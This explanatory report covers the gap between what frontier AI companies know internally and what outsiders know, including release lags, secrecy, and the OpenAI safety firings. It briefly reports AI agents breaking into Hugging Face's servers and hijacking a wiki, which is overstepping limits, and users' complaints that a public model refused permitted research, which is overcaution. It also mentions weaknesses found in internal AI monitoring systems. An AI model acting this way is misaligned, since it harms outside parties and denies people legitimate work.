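# The information gap between frontier AI companies and outside institutions

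## What do AI companies know that outsiders do not?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also compete. These companies use their newest models internally before selling them. During that time, a company's staff can know what a model does and how the company is using it, while governments, researchers, churches and the public have only older models and whatever the company chooses to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks.

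### The Riemann hypothesis

In a case from November 2026, a company knew of a major mathematical result days before the public did. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude late on a Sunday night. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he then messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it. Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public for the first time. Alpöge announced the proof that Friday, one day after the stock market debut. He wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect" (quoted in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*,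 2026). He may have meant only the US securities rules that limit what a company may say around a listing.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that a dinner guest asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off, when the proof was already four days old. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected it around 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though he adds that many of them had probably not updated their forecasts for some time.

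Outsiders could quickly check the proof itself because Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files on the University of Waterloo's servers and running the result through a second, independently written checker. Both finished without errors by the next day.

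How Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof is much harder to check, starting with which version of Claude was used. Press accounts of the November proof name only "Claude". In August 2026 Anthropic had announced a smaller result on the same problem, which raised the proven minimum share of the relevant points that lie where Riemann expected them from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits that result to an "unreleased research version" of the model, which nobody outside the company could try. It is reasonable to guess that the November proof also used a version unavailable to the public.

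Outsiders also don't know how much of the work the model did. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, thinks current AI could not have done it without months of expert guidance, and gives Alpöge a large share of the credit in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). The two views are partly compatible. A full record of the exchanges between Alpöge and Claude would resolve much of the remaining disagreement, but outsiders cannot reconstruct it from the Lean code. They also relied on Alpöge for the length of the written version. He said it was more than 250,000 pages, and journalists and commentators repeated the number, but three days later he admitted that it was a joke. The true figure was about 60,000, as Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians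 Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The company's knowledge had limits. In August Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques behind the smaller result to lead to a full proof. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist who had examined the August paper at Anthropic's request, told AFP in November that he "did not see this coming at all" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). The decisive work took about six weeks by Alpöge's own timeline, and Anthropic's advantage was that its staff learned of the change as it happened.

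### From training to release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and outsiders see different things at each.

To train a model, a company runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through it on thousands of chips, then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as intended. Outsiders can see the data centers but usually cannot tell whether a particular training run has begun, and companies treat that information as a business secret.

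AI companies can start using a model internally before they finish developing it. This is called internal deployment, the use of a model for work inside the company that built it, including work on its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have revealed about this stage, deliberately or not. Anthropic disclosed that its staff widely used the model Mythos late in its development. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

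The models that an AI company's staff use can differ a good deal from the ones it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because the company has not trained them to refuse harmful ones. Staff may also let an internal model read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, press coverage and rivals' tests, but they learn about internal use only from what the company tells them and the occasional leak.

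Testing overlaps with internal use. The company measures the model's abilities, looks for dangerous ones, and sometimes invites outside testers under an agreement. Those testers learn only some of what the company knows. Everyone else waits for the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks.

Some models next go to a limited group of customers or partners, who learn what the models can do by using them, while the public can only read descriptions. Anthropic, for instance, published detailed benchmark results for Mythos and reported a large jump in its hacking ability while the model was still unreleased.

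Once a model is publicly released, anyone with an account can test it, and independent knowledge of it grows fast. The release lag is the time between wide use inside the company and public release, which is weeks for some models and months for others. By the time it ends, staff may already be working with a newer model.

Part of the gap remains after a model is released. The public gets metered access to a version with safeguards, while staff can keep using the same model with fewer restrictions and far wider permissions. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed whenever it does sensitive work inside the company, such as researching new models or maintaining core systems, even if customers can buy it too. The order of stages is also a simplification. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can adjust an internal model continually, with no version number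 or launch date to mark the change.

### Product and conduct

The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox slips, while the buyer does not. This is a hidden fact about a product, and the buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect the car for an hour. If the buyer later leaves the car at a garage for a week, they won't know whether the garage locked it up at night or whether an apprentice took it out on the motorway. These are facts about conduct. An inspection afterwards might turn up a scratch, but to learn these facts reliably, the owner would need the garage's records or someone on the spot.

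A good test can show what an AI model can do, at least for one version on one day, but not how the company uses and guards the model. For example, a test cannot show whether staff read the model's logs or how often a person reviews the code the model writes.

Kwon and Casper compare AI with two older industries, and the comparison fits the distinction between product and conduct fairly well. Drug makers must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, and this information is mostly about the product. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, largely to watch conduct. For AI models that stay inside the company, they found very little mandatory disclosure as of January 2026. The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, and there is no agreement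 yet on what well-run internal use of AI looks like.

How a company uses its models internally also affects its next product. Amodei has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If that is right, someone who studies only the models on sale learns about an important cause of progress after it has already had its effect.

### What outsiders can work out for themselves

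The hidden information falls into seven rough kinds, and outsiders are not equally blind to all of them.

| Kind of information | What an outsider can partly infer | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | A minimum, from the best public model, and a trend, from past releases | Current results of internal models |
| Internal uses | Broad categories, from executives' remarks and company posts | Which tasks, for how long without supervision, with how much human review |
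| Safeguards | The strength of filters on public models, by attacking them | Monitoring of internal models, and whether staff follow the rules |
| Incidents | Those that harm someone outside or reach the press | Near misses and failures that staff caught |
| Training methods | General approach, from papers and from the behavior, speed and price of public models | Data, exact recipes, failed attempts |
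| Computing resources | Rough totals, from data centers, power contracts and chip sales | The split between customers and internal research |
| Plans | Direction, from hiring, construction and public statements | Release dates, and decisions to hold a model back |

Outsiders can use public models best to infer what AI abilities a company has, because a company can always use the product it sells. The company therefore has at least the abilities of its best public model, but outsiders can't tell from that model how much more it has. Prices are weaker evidence, because a high price may mean that the model is expensive to run or that customers will pay it.

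Outside analysts can locate data centers and estimate their capacity from power supply and satellite images, but they don't know how much of that capacity goes to internal work. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose this amount, because a model can perform far above its usual level when given more computing time on a problem. Two companies with the same model and equivalent data centers could therefore get very different results.

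Executives' statements also help outsiders, though executives choose which ones to make. Sam Altman of OpenAI set goals of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk wrote that Grok, xAI's model, would read every post on his social network, over 100 million posts and videos a day, to decide what to show people. Outsiders learned of this very large internal use of AI because Musk chose to post about it.

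Outsiders have almost no evidence from which to infer AI companies' incidents and internal safeguards. David Rein of METR, a US nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A researcher with access only to the public Claude could not have discovered them, because they were not in the product.

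Companies have some good reasons for withholding this information. Rivals could copy a disclosed workflow, and attackers could use a description of the safeguards to get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that a model that had itself gone wrong could do the same. Fear of embarrassment is a weaker reason, though they concede that no form of disclosure fully removes the risk of it, since a regulator may well dislike what an honest account contains.

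### Access, expertise and time

Outsiders can lack knowledge because they lack skill or because they lack access, and the Riemann proof illustrates both. Everyone had access to the Lean code, and Lean specialists checked it within days. Almost nobody had the skill to understand the mathematics, and Aaronson expects understanding it to take years. Mathematicians at other institutions had no access to the August model, so they could not have asked it a question, however skilled or patient they were.

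An institution that lacks access needs the company's permission or a law that requires the company to provide it. One that lacks expertise needs to hire experts or find an intermediary it trusts. A legislator may have full legal access to a system card several hundred pages long and still learn little from it. An institution that lacks time needs earlier notice or a later release, because even a competent tester who gets a model a few days before launch can run only the quickest tests.

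Governments and companies can easily choose the wrong remedy for the information gap. Publishing more documents does little for a ministry with no one to read them, and a well-staffed agency cannot test a model it does not know exists. Kwon and Casper describe this last problem as circular, because a regulator has to demand information to get it but needs information to know what to demand.

### Who needs to know

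The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do much of the official testing. They must decide which dangers to test for and when to warn ministers and officials. Both have had some access that the public lacks. Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The government testers found ways past these classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

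Legislators and regulators decide which companies and models the rules cover, and what those companies must report. METR and other independent evaluators have to judge whether a company's account of its risks is accurate. Churches decide what to teach their members about AI and whether to give moral support to calls for limits on it, generally without a laboratory of their own to consult. Academic researchers choose problems that may take years, sometimes without knowing that a company has already solved them. Voters, workers and investors make choices with less information than any of these groups. For example, the people who bought Anthropic shares on November 19 presumably did not know that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved that Sunday.

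Anthropic comes up often here, largely because it has given METR unusual access. Much less detail is public about internal practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies, but that is not evidence that their practices are better.

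## Why do so few people know what the newest models can do?

News of a new model spreads outward from the people who built it, and people at each step usually learn less, and later, than those before them.

### From the training team outward

The training team sees a model's scores rise during training and knows which earlier attempts failed. The team can keep this to itself for a long time. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Both figures come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

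Other staff come next, but some learn more than others because companies divide sensitive work into compartments. An engineer on one product may know little about a training run elsewhere in the building. Buck and Anders guess that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. The number of such employees is harder to estimate. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), over a thousand staff of the top AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. The companies therefore had at least that many employees, but the count doesn't show how many of them could use the newest model. Employees of one company also have mostly an outsider's knowledge of the others.

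Outside evaluators working under an agreement are a far smaller group. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists two private organizations, METR and Apollo Research, and the US and British government institutes as examples of its outside testers. Their access can be brief. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then let METR and Redwood examine its internal records for six days. METR has had unusually wide access at Anthropic. Evaluators may know more than most of the company's employees about the one matter they came to examine.

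After a company's own staff, government testers in the US and Britain are the next to learn what a new model can do. Selected customers follow, using the model on terms the company sets. Everyone else has to wait for published results or a public release. The test results for Mythos came out one month after Anthropic began using the model internally, and the company had not released it to the public when Buck and Anders wrote.

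Some outsiders have learned about a company's agents from warnings that the agents had misbehaved. Nolan writes that by the start of October 2026, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to "misaligned agent activity", including a second attack on the Australian government.

### How far ahead are insiders?

In Redwood's post, its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, estimates the insiders' advantage in months. He asks how much earlier he would have to learn everything he would otherwise learn later, including rumors, for that to be worth as much to him as the private information he would get from a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. He counts only information that helps in making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he did not run a proper survey and says he isn't very sure of the figure.

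He doesn't give separate figures in months for safety research, capabilities and algorithms, but he ranks safety research first. Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how they fix it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks very little about it is public. Some employees told him that inside information had moderately changed their views on the danger of misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference. One reader of Buck and Anders replied that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes its specification for model behavior and Anthropic writes about the subject.

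Insiders knew about the capabilities of GPT-4 and o1 long before the public did, but Shlegeris thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most employees of US companies expected.

He puts algorithms last, for two reasons. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind closed ones despite being trained with less computing power and worse data, so the closed companies' secret methods can't be worth very much. And most of what researchers know about misalignment does not depend on the details of training. He admits some exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data.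 Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped outsiders predict progress.

The argument from open-weight models is probably the weakest part of the case. Shlegeris himself notes that developers probably trained these models partly on the outputs of closed models, which would make the developers' methods look better than they are. One commenter had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and could not reconcile this with the claim that open models are close behind. Another thought open models look close mainly because their developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks, and because test questions leak into the training data.

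Commenters also questioned the measure. One wrote that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows it will succeed, and that hearing about it early could be worth more than a few months of ordinary news. Another wrote that reading about experiments teaches a researcher less than running them. Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months excludes that advantage because it counts only information, not the use of newer models.

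The estimate also covers only Shlegeris, who talks to company researchers all the time and occasionally hears things from them that sound like important secrets. The figure for a legislator or a bishop would surely be larger. Even a lead of 2.5 months can be long enough to start and finish a major result, since the decisive work on the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks by Alpöge's account.

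Shlegeris expects the lead to shrink at first, as competition speeds up releases. It could then grow a lot if one company pulls clearly ahead by using its own AI to speed up its research. That company would be under less pressure to release anything, and the gossip might stop too.

### The reasons for secrecy

Companies keep knowledge internal through access controls on their computers and confidentiality agreements with their staff. An agreement not to reveal a training recipe is ordinary business practice. OpenAI used to go further. Former employees said that when they resigned, it made them give up the right ever to criticize the company or risk losing vested shares worth millions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz followed the fallout in 2024 in *OpenAI #8*. Such a term suppresses opinions as well as facts, and a company can protect its trade secrets without it.

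The companies' most straightforward reason for limiting access is the risk of theft. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. A thief who copies the file has the model without the cost of training it, and the company can't take it back. Every extra person with access is one more person for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or trick. The danger can also come from inside the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

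Fear of theft justifies hiding the weights, the code and the details of the company's defenses. It is a much weaker reason to hide what the model can do, because nobody can rebuild the weights from a test score. Thieves can learn from a high score that a model is worth stealing, but companies publish high scores themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

A company also has reason to keep its methods from rivals. It found those methods through many expensive failures, which a rival who reads about them can avoid. Even a hint can help, since a rival who knows that an approach works can stop trying alternatives. The safety argument for secrecy is stronger than this commercial one. If the leading company is also the most careful, publishing its methods helps less careful companies catch up and leaves the leader less time for safety work.

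Companies have acted on this reasoning. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the training method, citing competition and safety as reasons.

The risk of helping rivals can justify keeping training recipes and data secret. It may also justify withholding, for some months, the fact that a new approach works, as with o1. It does not justify withholding how often a person checks an internal model's work, or whether an agent has escaped from a test, because a rival could not build anything with those facts. It is also a much stronger argument against publishing information than against sharing it with a government in confidence.

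Secrecy may hide more from the public than from rival companies. One commenter on Buck and Anders believed that much more information flows between the companies than from the companies to open research. Shlegeris says he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. Companies can also misjudge what their rivals know. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI was secretive about training models to reason step by step but wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it.

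The argument applies least to safety methods. Another commenter asked why companies guard these methods so closely, since they seem less commercially valuable than methods that make models more capable, and the moral case for sharing them is stronger. This may be partly because the two kinds of methods are hard to separate. Shlegeris notes that companies combine safety training with capability training, and that the details of the combination might matter.

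Another reason companies withhold information is the risk of misuse. If a company describes exactly how its model finds holes in software, or how somebody got past its safeguards, attackers can use the description the same day, while defenders may need weeks to install repairs. For biological weapons, there may be no repair. This risk justifies withholding working methods and unrepaired weaknesses, but usually not the fact that a model has a dangerous ability, which hospitals, banks and ministries need to know in order to prepare.

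A weakness can also become safe to publish with time. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI. METR reported vulnerabilities in the older version it had examined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones that affected the version in use, but METR had not verified this.

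Some secrecy seems to come from reluctance to publish bad news rather than from concerns about theft, rivalry or misuse. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew about it for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out. A company needs some time to investigate, and OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such events, but a delay of months looks more like reluctance. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

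### How information gets out

Some information gets out when employees leave. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to a researcher's decision to resign from Anthropic, a rival of the company responsible, and that the researcher's warnings then drew lawmakers' attention. People who resign can speak more freely than those who stay, but what they know goes out of date. If Shlegeris is roughly right, a departing researcher loses much of their advantage over outsiders within a few months. What they know about how a company makes decisions stays useful for longer, and Shlegeris thinks this knowledge is hard for outsiders to get and to apply to other companies. A former employee may also hold shares in the company, bear it a grudge or work for a competitor.

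In 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who make risk-related information public after other channels have failed. A letter like this shows that concern is widespread, but it can't contain much evidence, because signers who still work at the companies have to keep the information that worries them confidential.

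Leaks to the press contain more detail and are harder to judge. *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article on September 1, 2026, about security concerns over a secret technique behind OpenAI's model Astra. Readers can't tell whether an anonymous source saw the whole project or only one part of it, or what the source left out. The company can deny the story without showing any records. A leak also sets off a search for the leaker, which can make other employees more careful about talking to anyone.

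Whistleblowers have some legal protection, but mainly when they report a problem to the authorities or within their company. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. An employee who wants expert advice on whether a problem is serious may therefore be safest asking a government agency that has less expertise than those organizations.

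### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so safety work can catch up. The July open letter used the word.

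The three had also co-written, with others, a July 2025 paper. In it, they argued that people can detect some dangers by reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, but cautioned that this method is imperfect and might not last. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders see them.

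OpenAI has given a broadly consistent explanation for firing the three safety researchers, but little detail. It first said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9 it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three. OpenAI has not publicly described what any of them did.

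The researchers published a four-page letter on October 8, and each described on X what the company had told them. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job," but said the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody put this in writing.

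Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in the letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. All three denied leaking the concerns about Astra to *The Information*.

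The two sides differ most over METR. Korbak says OpenAI fired him because of his contact with METR. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when *Fortune* asked. It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of the conduct did involve such a group. METR declined to comment.

According to EconoTimes, the *Journal* reported on October 22 that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher known for his work at Redwood. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. Free Press Journal writes that the company suspected a leak of model designs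 to an outside expert. *Bloomberg* had earlier reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

If the researchers did pass on model designs, the fears of theft and of rivals would fully apply, and most companies would fire someone for it. The public evidence doesn't show that they did. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but security-minded people also use them routinely. The company apparently gave the three researchers different reasons for firing them, which would fit a pretext or, equally, an investigation that found several separate violations. The messages, the policies and the investigation's findings could settle much of this, but all of them are confidential, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

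Congressman Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation. Bullock thought the three would probably not count as whistleblowers under the law, but he withheld judgment on whether the company had acted rightly.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals may discourage other employees. Those who work with evaluators now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over information-handling rules, but not exactly what they did wrong. The three wrote that current staff were afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what outside auditors can see. An unnamed OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators wider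 access in September. By October 23, OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with them and would share more in the coming weeks, but gave no date.

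## Why are public models behind the ones used inside the companies, and by how much?

Employees of frontier AI companies know more than outsiders partly because they use better models every day. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude for the Riemann proof.

The release lag is how far behind the public is in time, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between the best internal model and the best public model on a given date. A three-month lag leaves outsiders only slightly behind if models improve slowly, but it can leave them a whole generation behind if models improve fast.

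### The work between internal use and release

A model can be good enough for a company's own researchers well before it is ready to sell. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from text. The pretraining loss measures how well it has learned, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward.

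This later training can improve a model a great deal. Kaplan compared models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company can therefore have a base model for months before it has the best version, and its staff can use the versions in between.

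Some of the later training is only for customers. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Anthropic needs Claude to be good at animated videos and PowerPoint slides to offer it as a general product, but not to use it for AI research.

Safety work also delays public release. The company first tests the model for dangerous abilities and builds classifiers to block dangerous requests, and more capable models need more of this work. Internal use often starts without equivalent protections. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

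Computing cost also delays public release. A company can afford to run a large, slow model for its researchers long before it can afford to run it for millions of customers, and chips that serve customers are not available for research. Engineers can make the model cheaper to run or train a smaller one to imitate it, but both take time.

A public release also involves product and legal work. Patel lists user interfaces, secure arrangements with the cloud companies that resell the model, public relations and lawyers. None of this is technically difficult, and a company can skip nearly all of it for a model that only its staff will use.

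Governments have recently begun to cause delays too. In mid-2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the blog AI Futures Notes. The post also cites laws in California and the European Union that require companies to complete certain assessments before releasing a model to the public. Such rules may be sensible, but those that apply only to public release lengthen the lag, because the company can keep using the model in the meantime.

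Finally, a company may finish a model and decide not to sell it. It may think the model is too dangerous, as Anthropic did for several months with Mythos. It may also want to keep a useful tool from its rivals. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that this second motive grows stronger as models get better at AI research, because selling such a model helps competitors catch up. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because in both cases they see only that the model has not been released.

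### When the public gets a restricted version

*Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post from late June, lists five things that could leave safety researchers, auditors and others outside the companies with less access than employees have. In the order of severity its author expected, they are models that are never released, models that are released late, safeguards, high prices or usage limits, and a lack of tools for adapting a model to a particular task. The last three can still limit outsiders after a model is released.

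Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, is a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The two "are the same underlying model", the company wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, and organizations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Several outside safety researchers complained about refusals in the comments on the forum post, whose author had not seen such complaints before and did not expect safeguards to matter much. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for their group's research on controlling AI, and that Fable refused a broader range of work. Another, who does strategy research and mostly asks the model to review documents and think things through, said that Fable blocked this reasonably often. These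 are only a few people's experiences, but they suggest that the public model is weaker for some kinds of work than its benchmark scores indicate.

Price matters less for now. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and twice that in a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. A token is a piece of text, often a short word. A university department can afford a fair amount of use at these prices, but not thousands of copies running around the clock, as a company might run for its own research. The forum post's author expects prices to rise as models use more computing power, but thinks charities could cover the cost for safety groups if the companies sold those groups access without a markup.

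Staff can also train an internal model further on the exact tasks they care about. The post's author doubts that this gives them a large advantage, because a model that is very good at the company's tasks will probably do well on similar ones. A commenter replied that people who study models, rather than use them to get work done, need tools for this training and access to a model's inner workings.

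### Dated cases

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a long lag. Anthropic first deployed it internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. Even then, the company gave it only to a limited number of partners, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything as good. AI Frontiers had proposed this use of the lag in August 2025, calling it an "adaptation buffer".

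Nine days after announcing Mythos, Anthropic announced a weaker model for the public, Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a blog analysis of the jump in ability, Opus 4.7 fell on the company's older, slower trend of improvement. Someone who judged Anthropic by Opus 4.7 would have concluded that nothing unusual was happening. In this case, a careful reader could have learned otherwise from the Mythos test results, which Anthropic had published.

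Fable 5, the first public version of this model family, came out in June. It had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, 0.250, which suggests the two had the same base. Anthropic soon withdrew Fable 5. One commenter on the forum post remembered it being up for "the day or so", and the US export controls date from the same period.

| Model | Known inside the company | Available outside |
|---|---|---|
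| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Gold-medal-level result in July 2025 | Still unreleased on August 28, 2025, with release months away. OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-5, that month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use from February 24, 2026 | Glasswing partners from April 7, 2026. Not public in late June |
| Claude Fable 5 | Apparently the same base as Mythos Preview | Public in June 2026, then withdrawn for a time |
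| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Finished by June 2026 | US government restricted its public release in mid-2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's engineers used it before release | Public on November 9, 2026 |
| Three unnamed Anthropic models | Dated August, September and November 2026 | None public by December 4, 2026 |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | Dated November 2026 | Not public when OpenAI disclosed it on November 22, 2026 |

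Internal dates are less certain than public release dates because no single date marks a model's creation and companies choose which milestones to reveal. Anthropic, for example, had an internal model in August with a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237. If that model was an early version of Fable 5.2, the lag was about three months, but Anthropic has not said that it was.

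There is less evidence about other companies. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that Google's engineers used "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on the company's private data and available only to staff. It also reported that a US government employee had accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models that July. Both companies clearly had models that the public couldn't use, but neither report shows how much better those models were. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in November and December 2026, some people online called on Google to do the same.

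### The gap in points and months

Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026) gives the most useful estimate of the average gap. It uses a chart METR published in November 2026, which shows AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and several internal ones. Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one for every day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points. The average rises to 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable was withdrawn, and another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

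Five points is roughly one model generation. Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August, a difference of 4.7.

Brinton's figure probably understates how far ahead the best-informed insiders were. METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, but the people who trained it had it earlier. The figure also covers only one company, and the scores are uncertain.

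The gap varies a lot around this average. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) reread the same chart and noticed that two of the internal models shared dates with public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. The user took these to be different versions of the same pretrained models. The difference is only about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year. Much of the average gap must therefore come from the months when Anthropic had Mythos and the public did not.

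This fits an informal estimate that the release lag is two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a newly trained one. Mythos Preview was an exception, with a lag of more than four months.

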